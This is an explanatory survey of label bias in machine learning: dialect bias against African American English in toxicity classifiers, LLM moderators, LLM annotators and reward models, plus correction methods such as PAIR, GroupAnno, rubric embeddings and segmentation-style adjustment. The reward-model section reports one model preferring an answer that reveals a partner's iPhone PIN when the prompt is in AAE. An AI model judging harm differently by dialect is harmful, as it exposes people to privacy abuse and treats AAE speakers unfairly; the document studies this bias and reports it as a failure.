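None of these methods is plain reweighing. Zhou and colleagues mention a reweighting method by Mozafari and co-authors that had some effect on racial bias, but they left testing it to future work. They also left out training against an adversary that predicts the dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) had reported that this training substantially reduces false positives on AAE, but Zhou and colleagues considered the fairness improvements small.

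### Relabelling tweets through translation

The relabelling worked in three steps:

1. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, four examples of AAE sentences with translations into white-aligned English. They then had it translate the AAE tweets from the training data.
2. Two classifiers judged the translations. One had learned from the original tweets and the other from translated ones.
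3. If annotators had marked a tweet as toxic but either classifier considered its translation harmless, the tweet's label changed to harmless.

In one tweet, the author tells people not to be mad "if I forget about yo ass", which GPT-3 translated as "if I forget about you". The classifier rated the translation non-toxic, so the tweet lost its toxic label. In total, the method changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets, or 12%.

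Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84% of them. If that rate holds for all 954, about 150 changes were wrong. With only 50 tweets, the rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. They didn't check the toxic labels that stayed the same, so the 84% doesn't show how much of the bias the method found. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, information about dialect or race reduced the share of "yes" answers to whether a tweet could offend anyone by 22% to 29%. The questions and tweets differ, but the comparison suggests that 12% may be too few.

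The method assumes that an AAE tweet and its translation deserve the same label, which is reasonable if the translation changes only the dialect. In the example above, GPT-3 also removed a swear word, but this does no harm because the word is part of an ordinary AAE construction. Removing a swear word from a hostile tweet could remove the hostility, and the method would then label a real insult as harmless. Zhou and colleagues accept that the assumption fails when a translation replaces a mention of a minority with a mention of a majority. They also warn that GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE and sometimes produces toxic text, and they advise against using the method in practice.

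Another weakness is that the relabeling only changes toxic labels to harmless ones. Doing this to 954 AAE tweets will tend to make a classifier more lenient towards AAE, even if the tweets are poorly chosen. Relabeling 954 randomly chosen toxic AAE tweets as a control would show how much the translations contributed. The experiment is still good evidence that correcting even a small share of the labels can do more than removing two thirds of the data. For real datasets, Zhou and colleagues recommend translations written by people, and annotators who speak AAE or are experts. These annotators could also supply a small set of trusted labels for testing.

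### Language models as moderators

Perspective is now being retired, and websites increasingly use large language models to moderate comments. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight of these models on 300 posts that each contain one of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. At least five members of the group that the slur targets had judged whether each post used the word as an insult or in a reclaimed sense, such as to express pride or friendship. They made these judgments assuming that the post's author belonged to the group.

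The systems agreed poorly with the majority of these annotators. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than random. Over all posts, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, it was negative for almost every system and never higher than 0.04. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so always answering "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only two systems did better than that, and only when their instructions included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

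Part of the failure comes from using the systems for a task they weren't built for. WildGuard, for example, flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers built it to check requests to a chatbot. The models were also far from the newest, and GPT-4o, the best known of them, dates from 2024.

ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, estimates the probability that a post violates a written policy. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for insulting ones. The F1 score for recognizing reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system tested. But ShieldGemma was no better at telling the two kinds of post apart. The added sentence made it more lenient towards both, much as reweighing moves the cutoff for a whole group, and therefore more likely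 to miss real abuse.

Sabadin and colleagues make the same point about dialects in general. A system that is less sensitive to a dialect flags fewer harmless remarks by its speakers, but it also protects those speakers less. They want researchers to measure both errors together. The direction of the bias can also differ between systems. *Not Safe for All* (2026) examined the safety filters of image generators, which check a user's request before producing a picture. One filter blocked harmless requests in AAE too readily, while OpenAI's moderation system was more likely to miss harmful requests when they were in AAE. Making both more lenient towards AAE would help with the first problem but cause OpenAI's system to miss more harmful requests.

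### Language models as annotators

Language models also increasingly do the labelling. If they judged AAE fairly, replacing crowd workers with them would leave less bias to correct. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organizations between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 20 short messages expressing frustration or confrontation, each in standard English and in AAE. The AAE versions used a fixed list of grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" or using "ain't". The models had to answer yes or no to whether each message was toxic and whether it was angry.

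Of the 19 models, 18 labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, by 9 percentage points on average. All 19 labeled them angry more often, by 15 points on average, and this difference was statistically significant for nine models. Because each pair of messages has the same content, a real difference in toxicity can't explain the gap, though it might for collected tweets. But 20 messages are a small sample, and rule-generated AAE may sound less natural than what people write.

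The gaps were much larger for introductions that people might write about themselves. When the introduction was in AAE, the share of "yes" answers was 77 percentage points lower on whether the tone was professional and 31 points lower on whether the writer should be hired. In a separate experiment with names, the models recommended hiring people with typically Black names slightly more often than people with typically white ones. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected discrimination by name, the bias auditors look for most often, but left bias against dialect largely uncorrected.

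He doubts that the usual check, comparing a model's labels with a small sample of human ones, would reveal the problem. If a model has the same bias against AAE as the annotators, its toxicity labels will match theirs.

### Reward models and the answers people prefer

Human judgements also influence how chatbots write. Developers ask annotators which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict the choice, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rules to translate the prompts and answers into AAE and assumed that the better answer remained better.

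All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAE. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, with a maximum of 7, and was statistically significant for 12 models. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred the answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" All 17 also scored answers in mainstream English higher than the same answers in AAE, even when the prompt was in AAE.

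The translations may be partly responsible. AAE speakers rated the output of the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural, so the models may have been reacting to awkward writing. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. Six models significantly preferred mainstream English, nine significantly preferred AAE and two showed no significant preference. However, most of these texts were social media posts without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

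Mire and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy partly to a shortage of AAE in the data that reward models learn from. More AAE text would address that shortage, but annotators would still have to choose the better answers, and those who find the dialect offensive could pass their bias on to the model. It's also unclear which dialect a chatbot should use. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that wrote in AAE less trustworthy than one that wrote in standard English.

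## Balancing the annotators instead of the examples

The methods in earlier sections change how much each photograph, student or tweet counts, but rebalancing can also change how much each annotator counts. Crowd workers often differ from the general public in age, education and cultural background. If these differences affect how they label, a classifier trained on their labels reproduces the views of an unrepresentative group.

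Survey researchers have the same problem when too few young people answer a poll, and they correct for it by giving more weight to those who did. This method is called post-stratification, and Shah and colleagues recommended it for countering label bias. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) adapted it to machine learning in *Correcting Annotator Bias in Training Data*. It uses the annotator's group, whereas reweighing uses the group of the person being judged. How much it can achieve depends on how much groups of annotators disagree.

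### Differences between groups of annotators

*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) compared how different groups of people labelled comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. About ten crowd workers judged each comment and gave details about themselves. Each row of the table compares how often two groups applied a label, counting only comments that both groups judged.

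| Annotators | Labelled toxic | Labelled aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 12.1% / 16.4% | 17.7% / 21.4% |
| Under 30 / over 30 | 12.5% / 15.1% | 17.8% / 20.9% |
| Without / with a bachelor's degree | 15.2% / 12.6% | 20.3% / 17.6% |
| Native / non-native speakers of English | 16.9% / 11.8% | 23.2% / 16.1% |

The rows overlap, since a woman over 30 counts in several of them. When Liu and colleagues analysed the four characteristics together, age and native language usually had a significant effect on annotators' error rates, and education never did. They had no true labels, so they counted a label as an error if it differed from the majority vote.

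Other datasets show different patterns. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined labels of whether tweets were sexist and found that annotators' ethnicity had a large effect, while their gender and age had no significant effect. The odds that a Black annotator called a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a white annotator, and a Latino annotator's odds were 0.46 times those of a white annotator. If a white annotator has an even chance of calling a tweet sexist, the chance is 85% for a Black annotator and 32% for a Latino one. Most tweets are less ambiguous than that, and differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in the labels.

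The direction of the disagreement can depend on which group a text is about. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group that a text targets with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders gave lower ratings than members to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. So an annotator pool without Black or Asian members could rate content about Black people too harshly and content about Asian people too leniently.

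Annotators' attitudes can also affect their labels. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language. In one of them, they split the annotators at random into two equal groups and looked for effects that appeared in both. The only characteristic that had an effect by itself in both groups was how much annotators valued protecting others from harm. About half of all the effects, including those of combinations of characteristics, appeared in only one group, so weights calculated from patterns in a single pool of annotators may be unreliable.

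### Individuals differ more than groups

People with similar backgrounds often disagree. In *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society*, Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues (2023) asked three New Zealanders whether 285 computer-generated texts portrayed a person positively, negatively or neutrally. All three were men between 20 and 40 with at least a master's degree, though only one was Māori. They agreed on 96 texts, about a third.

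Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, used five datasets with 2,614 annotators in total to test how well a language model could learn to predict individual ratings from a person's age, gender, race and education. Adding these four facts to the text improved the predictions a little, but adding an arbitrary number that identified the annotator improved them much more. Once the number was included, the demographic facts didn't improve the predictions any further. They also barely helped to predict the ratings of people who weren't in the training data. They had helped mainly with annotators who had a unique combination of characteristics, so the model was apparently using them to identify individuals.

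Maurer and colleagues found a statistical reason for some of the conflicting results. One of their datasets contains 13,036 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are, from only 262 people. An earlier analysis had found significant differences by race, age and education. When Maurer and colleagues repeated it and accounted for each annotator's personal tendency to rate high or low, none of the differences remained significant.

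The estimates hardly changed. In both versions, Black annotators rated comments about 0.29 points higher than white annotators on a five-point scale. But the standard errors became about three and a half times as large, because the earlier analysis had treated some 50 ratings from one person as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. The data are therefore compatible with real group differences, but 262 people are too few to establish them. Weighting has the same weakness, because if a pool includes only three people from some group, giving them more weight amplifies whatever is peculiar to those three.

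*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, explains why small group effects can still matter. It covers three datasets in which many people rated each text. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation among labels for the same text, and two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

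Even when the share of explained variation is this low, the gap between groups can be sizeable. Suppose two equally large groups judge a comment, and half of all the annotators call it offensive. If the proportions who call it offensive differ by d between the groups, that difference explains d² of the variation. A gap of 10 points (45% against 55%) explains 1%, and a gap of 25 points explains about 6%.

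Wang and colleagues split each label into a baseline for the text, a deviation typical of the annotator's group and a personal remainder. Averaging the labels of n annotators divides the variance of the remainder by n but leaves the group's deviation unchanged. Demographics can therefore predict one person's labels poorly and still affect the average, which weights are meant to correct.

They tested this with language models that had to predict people's labels. Telling the models to reason about each annotator's demographics raised the average F1 score for individual labels only from 0.410 to 0.426, but it reduced the mean squared error for a text's average label from 0.191 to 0.128. Without demographic information, the models too often predicted that almost nobody would find a text offensive. Mentioning the annotators' backgrounds made such predictions rarer, which may by itself explain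 part of the drop in error.

### Eight lenient raters and two strict ones

To match a pool to a population, each group of annotators gets the weight

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

Suppose ten people rate every comment. Eight belong to a lenient group and two to a strict one, but the population is evenly split between the two groups. To match the population, each lenient label gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each strict label a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A strict label then counts four times as much as a lenient one, so adding three copies of every strict label has the same effect.

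| Comment | Lenient raters who object | Strict raters who object | Whole pool, unweighted | Whole pool, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 15% | 7% | 10% |
| Borderline | 30% | 80% | 40% | 55% |
| Clear insult | 90% | 100% | 92% | 95% |

The error in the unweighted pool is the gap between the groups multiplied by how far the pool's composition is from the target. For the borderline comment, that is 50 points × 0.3 = 15 points. Reweighting changes all three percentages, but only the borderline comment crosses 50%. The correction would therefore make little difference on most comments to a classifier that answers yes or no, while one that reports probabilities would benefit on all of them.

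These weights are right only for this population. If 80% of the population were lenient, the original 40% would be correct and the weights would introduce a 15-point error.

Weighting also makes the average less precise, because counting two people's opinions more heavily doesn't add any new ones. If ratings vary equally within both groups, the weighted average of the ten ratings is only as precise as an average of 6.4 ratings from an evenly split pool.

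### Copying labels with PAIR

Eckman and colleagues call their method Population-Aligned Instance Replication, or PAIR. It has four steps:

1. Find out which characteristics of annotators influence the labels for the task.
2. Record these characteristics for every annotator, and look up their distribution in the population, for example in a census.
3. Calculate the weight of each group.
4. Copy labels from under-represented groups until the dataset matches the population, then train on it as usual.

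They tested the last step in a simulation based on 3,000 tweets. Fifteen people had judged whether each tweet contained offensive language and whether it contained hate speech. For each tweet, Eckman and colleagues drew 12 of the 15 judgements at random and calculated p, the share of "yes" answers. They then invented a population with equal numbers of two types of people, who say "yes" with these probabilities:

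lenient: p − β, but never below 0

strict: p + β, but never above 1

The bias β ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. For each value, they simulated labels for four training sets. The last column of the table shows the expected share of "yes" labels when neither limit applies.

| Training set | Lenient labels per tweet | Strict labels per tweet | Expected share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | p |
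| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 | p − β/3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 | p − β/2 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice | p |

They trained RoBERTa on 2,000 of the tweets and tested it on 500 others against the balanced labels, averaging the results of five runs. They measured calibration error as the average distance between the model's predicted probability and the share of "yes" labels in the balanced data.

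For offensive language, PAIR restored calibration. The models trained on the balanced and adjusted sets had similar errors, which did not grow with β. The errors of the two unbalanced models were larger and grew with β.

PAIR made little difference to the F1 score, which depends only on yes-or-no predictions. All four models scored about the same, and all got worse as β increased. The imbalance did little damage here because, even at a β of 0.30, it lowers the expected share of "yes" by only 10 points, so the majority changes only for tweets with p between 0.5 and 0.6.

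The results for hate speech were less clear. Half of the tweets had a p of 0.17 or less. At a β of 0.30, a lenient person never calls such a tweet hateful, while a strict person does so up to 47% of the time, so their deviations from p no longer cancel out. Eckman and colleagues therefore repeated the training with only the ambiguous tweets, those with p between 0.4 and 0.6. PAIR then brought calibration close to that of the balanced model for both offensive language and hate speech, and it also improved the F1 score for offensive language. But there were only 267 ambiguous tweets for offensive language and 360 for hate speech.

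Conditions in the simulation were ideal for PAIR. Group membership was the only source of disagreement beyond chance, both types had judged every tweet, and the population's composition was known exactly. The simulated bias was also strong. Even a β of 0.05 puts the two types 10 points apart, and a β of 0.30 puts them up to 60 points apart. The largest average gap among the Wikipedia annotators was 7 points, which would put the unbalanced set off by little more than one point. Gaps are probably larger on ambiguous comments, so weighting can help most there.

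Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried a similar correction in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, training language models on real people's ratings of chatbot answers. In one version, they used only the ratings from a panel of 145 people that matched US adults on seven characteristics. In another, they kept all the raters and weighted each by the chance of being drawn for such a panel. They judged the resulting models against 75 principles written by a representative US panel.

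The weighted version consistently did better than no weighting, but training on the panel alone did best. This is surprising, because Sana and colleagues proved that the weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels they could have drawn. They trained on only one panel, so its better result may be partly luck. The panel's members also matched the US population only on the seven characteristics, and some lived in other countries.

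### Inferring a true label with GroupAnno

Liu and colleagues use annotators' groups for a different purpose. Their method, GroupAnno, assumes that every text has a true label and that different groups of annotators make different mistakes in reporting it. The method does not use a target population.

GroupAnno describes each annotator by their sensitivity, the probability that they answer "yes" when the true label is positive, and their specificity, the probability that they answer "no" when it is negative. It models each as the sum of an overall average, an effect for every group the annotator belongs to, and a personal deviation. The estimates for someone who has labelled only a few texts therefore start from the error pattern typical of their groups.

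Neither the true labels nor the error patterns are known, so the method estimates them in turn:

1. Start with the share of annotators who answered "yes" as the probability that a text's true label is positive.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the annotators' sensitivity and specificity, and to train a classifier on the texts.
3. Recalculate the probability for each text from the classifier's prediction and the annotators' answers.
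4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

The third step uses Bayes' theorem:

probability of a positive true label = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Here p is the classifier's prediction, a is the probability of the annotators' answers if the true label is positive, and b is their probability if it is negative.

GroupAnno and PAIR can reach opposite conclusions from the same answers. Suppose one of eight lenient raters and both of two strict raters call a comment offensive. If PAIR weights the two groups equally, it estimates that 56% of the population finds the comment offensive. Now suppose lenient raters have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95, strict raters have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.6, and the classifier gives the comment a 0.5 probability of being offensive. GroupAnno's formula then gives only a 14% probability that the comment is truly offensive.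 Strict raters often object to harmless comments, and more of the lenient raters would probably have flagged this one if it were offensive.

Liu and colleagues tested GroupAnno on artificial data with known true labels and 40 simulated annotators. On one of two artificial datasets, majority voting recovered 71.6% of the true labels, a method that models only individual annotators recovered 91.1%, and GroupAnno recovered 92.5%. On the Wikipedia comments, classifiers trained with GroupAnno were 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points more accurate than with the individual method. Most of the improvement therefore came from modelling each person's errors, which fits the finding that individuals differ more than groups.

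GroupAnno also keeps each annotator's error rates the same for every text, so it can't represent an annotator who is harsh only on African American English, or a group that is strict about content on Black people and lenient about content on Asian people. PAIR avoids this problem because it makes no assumption about who is strict, and its weighted average reflects the labels each group gives a particular text.

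### When weights on annotators can work

Weighting can correct an annotator pool only if groups of annotators label differently, the dataset records who belongs to which group, and the composition of the target population is known. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026), a paper on survey statistics, formally states two further assumptions. People with the same recorded characteristics must give the same answers on average in the sample as in the population, and every combination of characteristics that occurs in the population must also occur in the sample.

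The first of these is doubtful for crowd work, because a retired man who labels tweets for pay may not be typical of retired men. Eckman and colleagues add that some annotators misreport their characteristics, and that weighting reduces bias only if the recorded characteristics are related to the labels. Most datasets do not record annotators' characteristics.

The second assumption fails if none of the annotators belong to an affected group. The group's share of the pool is then zero, so the formula for its weight divides by zero, and there are no labels to copy. Giving another group more weight can't replace the missing labels unless that group happens to judge the same way.

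Like majority voting, weighting can't remove a bias that all the groups share. If lenient and strict raters both call a friendly remark in African American English offensive 60% of the time, any weighting of the two groups still gives 60%. GroupAnno fails here as well, because it starts from the annotators' answers and can't detect an error that all the groups make equally often.

Including annotators who see the error doesn't necessarily correct the labels if those annotators are a minority. Suppose speakers of African American English make up 10% of the population and call the remark offensive 5% of the time, while everyone else does so 60% of the time. A representative pool would still label it offensive 54.5% of the time. Giving the speakers half of the weight would reduce this to 32.5%, but then the labels would no longer represent the population. GroupAnno may even treat the speakers'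 correct answers as errors because they differ from the consensus.

### Is there a true label to recover?

Whether 54.5% is a mistake depends on what the labels should represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. The paper is mainly about people whose judgements shape chatbots, but many of its examples concern harmful or offensive text.

Annotators may be needed only to apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to label. The correct label is then the one the designers would have chosen, and they can overrule any annotator. Disagreement is noise, and there is normally no reason to weight annotators by group.

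Annotators may instead provide evidence, and Coyne stresses that it matters what the evidence is about. If the question is what a remark means, people who know the dialect give better evidence than people who don't, and a representative sample of the public includes many who don't. Correcting the labels then means giving more weight to those who understand the remark. If the question is what the community finds offensive, the task is to measure the distribution of opinions. That requires a representative pool, and 54.5% is the right answer even if some of the people behind it misunderstood the remark.

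In Coyne's third model, annotators have authority, like a small legislature. Their decision counts because they fairly represent the people the system affects, whether or not a correct answer exists. Correcting bias then means fixing how annotators are selected or how their votes are combined. Whether a minority should have more than its proportional share of the vote becomes a question of fairness, which statistics can't settle.

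Researchers who doubt that subjective tasks have a single true label, such as Maurer and colleagues, treat disagreement between annotators as information. In their data, women may rate comments with certain sexual slurs as more toxic than men do. If this difference is systematic, merging everyone's labels into one would hide it. But treating every judgement as equally valid would also preserve mistakes. An annotator who thinks "I saw his ass yesterday" is an insult is unfamiliar with a grammatical construction, and it would be odd to preserve that as a perspective.

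Most labels for toxic language mix the two kinds of question, because an annotator has to understand what the author meant and also decide whether it is acceptable. Coyne recommends separating such components and treating each according to its purpose. Speakers of a dialect could judge what a remark means, and a representative panel could decide which kinds of remark a website should remove. Each question would have to be worded for its purpose. Annotators who are asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" give evidence about the community, while those who are asked whether a system should be able to produce a text make a decision.

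The choice also affects how to check the labels. High agreement between annotators is a good sign if they are trying to report the same fact, but if they are meant to represent a divided population, it may mean the pool is too uniform.

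## Corrections that draw on information beyond the biased labels

Some corrections bring in information that the biased labels don't contain, because weighting annotators can't remove an error they all share and weighting examples can't identify which labels are wrong. Chen and Joo did this with action units, and Zhou and colleagues did it with translated tweets. Newer methods use a list of admissions criteria, the annotations of a group that annotators treated well, a model trained on other data, or a small set of trusted labels. If this outside information is wrong, the correction will be too, so users need a way to check the information.

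### How a gender penalty reaches the predictions

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each applicant from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as true labels and created biased ones by raising each man's score and lowering each woman's by a random amount that averaged b points. At the maximum b of 2.5, men gain an average of 5 points relative to women, which is large given that most of the original scores lie between 10 and 17.

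A model that predicts scores from CVs, essays and letters needs the text in numerical form, usually as an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. The embeddings did not include the applicants' stated gender, but a simple model could still infer it from them with an AUC of 0.996.

To measure bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and cues such as membership of a sorority. A model's bias is the average difference between its predictions for the two versions. If the penalty depends only on gender, the best prediction of the biased score from a representation R of the application is

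true score expected from R + women's shift + (men's shift − women's shift) × P(man | R)

The last term grows with how male the application looks. Subtracting the prediction for the female version from the one for the male version gives

bias with biased labels = bias with true labels + (men's shift − women's shift) × change in P(man | R)

The shifts here are +b and −b, so they differ by 2b. Switching from the female to the male version raised P(man | R) by 0.91 on average. The bias with true labels was −0.64 points, in women's favour. For b = 1, the formula gives −0.64 + 2 × 0.91 = 1.18 points in favour of men, and for b = 2.5 it gives 3.91. Isley and colleagues measured biases close to these predictions.

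The −0.64 doesn't mean that the officers favoured women. If women have more experience of public service, for example, and the embedding captures this poorly, a model will use signs of gender as a substitute. Isley and colleagues suggest that something similar could explain Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The usual explanation is that Amazon's hiring records were biased.

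### Replacing free text with 396 criteria

The formula shows how to block the penalty without changing the labels. If R reveals nothing about gender, the change in P(man | R) is zero, so the penalty can't make the model treat the two versions differently.

Deleting names, pronouns and similar cues wasn't enough, since embeddings of the redacted applications still revealed gender with an AUC of 0.813. Isley and colleagues instead built a representation from 396 criteria that the admissions officers consider relevant. Of these, 335 concern transcripts, such as grades in particular subjects, 39 concern letters of recommendation, 14 concern essays and 8 concern CVs. The language model GPT-5-mini scored each application on the criteria. These scores and some structured data revealed gender with an AUC of only 0.617.

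The researchers then simulated admitting the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. With ordinary embeddings, the share of women in the admitted group fell as b rose, reaching practically zero at b = 2.5. With the criteria, the model's bias stayed close to zero for every b, and the admitted group had higher true scores and a better gender balance than under any other method tested.

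One of the alternatives averaged the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This guarantees zero bias by the researchers' measure, but it admitted substantially fewer women than the criteria did. Averaging removed the embedding model's small preference for women, which had partly made up for qualifications the model couldn't detect.

A model that used both the embeddings and the criteria predicted the biased scores better than a model that used only the criteria, but it predicted the true scores worse.

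The test favours the criteria in one respect. Isley and colleagues developed them with the admissions officers whose scores served as the true labels, and looked for missing criteria when a preliminary model disagreed sharply with the officers. When the researchers replaced these scores with first-year grades in quantitative courses, the criteria again selected better students than embeddings did. Grades are less open to this objection, but only students who enrolled have them. The comparison also didn't include reweighting, so it can't show whether weights would have failed.

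### Criteria that carry the bias themselves

Isley and colleagues also simulated evaluators who reward degrees in economics, business and engineering, which mostly men had taken, and penalize all other degrees. The criteria include an applicant's degree subject, so the model learned to overvalue these subjects. Its predictions still didn't change when the applicant's gender was switched from male to female, and it admitted more women than a model with embeddings. But as the reward grew, the true scores of the group it admitted fell, eventually below those of the group admitted by the model with embeddings.

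Switching names and pronouns therefore tests for only one kind of bias. It would also miss bias in the documents themselves. If professors praise women less warmly than equally good men, a criterion for the strength of a recommendation passes that bias on to the model.

A user can check whether the criteria reveal gender and whether the language model scores the male and female versions of an application alike. Most score differences here were close to zero, but scores on some criteria shifted detectably. It is harder to establish whether each criterion deserves its weight. Later grades or job performance can help, although the organization observes them only for the people it accepted. The method also takes a lot of experts' time, and it suits decisions where they can say what they are looking for.

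### Outlines that are too tight for one group

In image segmentation, a label is a mask that marks each pixel as inside or outside a region. To study biased masks, Parikh and colleagues needed correct ones for comparison, so their most controlled test used 30,000 photographs of faces instead of medical images. They left the men's masks unchanged and shrank a chosen share of the women's.

They also used two sets of biomedical images that people had outlined in different styles. For images of brain tumour cells, they tinted some pictures to create an artificial group and gave that group looser outlines. For 2,394 photographs of skin lesions, they gave some of the images of darker skin outlines from annotators who drew more loosely.

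They scored predictions by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and reference masks divided by the total area the two cover. After they shrank half of the women's masks, the IoU gap between men and women was 11.4 points on the observed masks and 5.5 on the correct ones. When they shrank three quarters of the masks, the gap fell to 10.0 points on the observed masks but rose to 17.0 on the correct ones.

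To find suspicious masks without correct ones, Parikh and colleagues adapted a method called confident learning:

1. Divide the images into five parts, and predict the masks in each part with a model trained on the other four.
2. Calculate the model's average confidence in "inside" for pixels that annotators marked as inside, and likewise for "outside".
3. Flag a pixel if the model contradicts the annotator with at least the average confidence for the answer it prefers.
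4. Compare the rate of flagged pixels between groups, and count whether the annotators' masks are mostly too large or too small.

The rate stayed around 3% for men. For women, it rose from 3.1% when no masks were shrunk to 9.3% when a quarter were and 15.0% when half were. The method also correctly indicated that the women's masks were too small.

The method works only if the model has learned from enough correct masks for its predictions to differ from the wrong ones. When all the women's masks were too small, the model partly learned to draw them that way, and the signal weakened. On the tumour cells, where the two styles differ in only about 4% of pixels, the rate hardly changed. Predictions can also differ from the masks for other reasons. Before the researchers added any bias to the skin images, the rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin, which could reflect careless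 outlines or lesions that are harder to see.

### Using one group's annotation style for everyone

To correct the masks, Parikh and colleagues let the network learn a separate annotation style for each group. The network multiplies each internal feature f by one number and adds another, and both numbers depend on the group g:

adjusted f = γ(g) × f + δ(g)

The rest of the network is the same for both groups. In training, the adjustment for women can learn the annotators' tendency to draw women's masks too small. For predictions, the network uses the men's adjustment for everybody, so it outlines women's faces the way annotators outlined men's.

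The table gives the average IoU on the reference masks, followed by the gap between the groups. In the columns for faces and skin lesions, the annotators' bias affects half of the disadvantaged group.

| Method | Faces | Tumour cells | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 93.1 / 5.5 | 91.2 / 4.4 | 81.7 / 19.6 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 93.0 / 5.6 | 92.0 / 3.4 | 79.6 / 13.6 |
| Reference style, chosen by the researchers | 96.8 / 0.5 | 91.8 / 3.6 | 85.8 / 6.7 |
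| Reference style, chosen automatically | 93.7 / 4.2 | 92.5 / 3.2 | 87.4 / 6.2 |

The method worked best on faces, where the researchers had created the bias and knew that the men's masks were correct. Even when all the women's masks were too small, the method still reduced the gap from 21.0 points to 8.9. On the tumour cells, it did no better than the simple penalty.

The method uses outside information about which group has the better masks. If the men's masks are also too small, the network will draw masks that are too small for everyone. The gap between the groups may then close, so the method would appear to work when the groups are compared, even though every prediction is wrong. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reproduce the bias in this case.

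The automatic version picks as its reference the group whose masks the network fits more easily early in training. It chose correctly in all of Parikh and colleagues' tests, but a group's masks can also be easy to fit because the images are simple or because annotators made the same mistake every time. Parikh and colleagues recommend expert inspection or a verified subset instead. An expert could redraw a random sample of masks from each group, without seeing the originals, and check whether the reference group's original masks are systematically too large or too small.

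### Choosing training examples with a trusted model

A reference model can also help to decide which examples to train on. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection*, build on a rule that gives each example the score

loss under the current model − loss under a reference model

The loss is high when a model gives the observed label a low probability. Suppose the current model gives three labels probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.95, and the reference gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.95. The scores are about 1.1, −1.8 and 0. The rule favours the first label, which is plausible but which the model hasn't learned yet. It avoids the second, which is probably a mistake, and gives low priority to the third, which the model has already learned.

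The original rule needs a reference model trained on clean data. Zhang, Li and colleagues replaced that model with CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, and added a term meant to counteract CLIP's own bias. At each step, they trained on the 32 highest-scoring examples out of about 320. They tested the method on photographs of faces after adding 20% and 40% label bias.

At the 40% level, accuracy at recognizing heavy makeup was 85.2%, versus 81.0% with randomly chosen examples. The demographic parity gap between women and men fell from 31 points to 20. The higher accuracy is encouraging, but the smaller gap may not be. Women presumably wear heavy makeup much more often than men, so a perfect classifier would have a large gap.

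It is also unclear how much CLIP contributed. Its own accuracy on this task was about 62%, with a gap of about 60 points. In the published final formula, an example's score rises when CLIP rates its label as implausible, which is the opposite of the original rule's purpose. This may be a misprint, because the method selected fewer biased labels than random sampling did.

*Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* describes a related method, Fair-BADS, which rebalances the data by learning a weight for every training example. The weights depend on a small additional dataset whose labels are assumed to be fair. The method trains a separate version of the model for each group and pulls the versions towards a common centre.

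### FairBatch without a trusted reference

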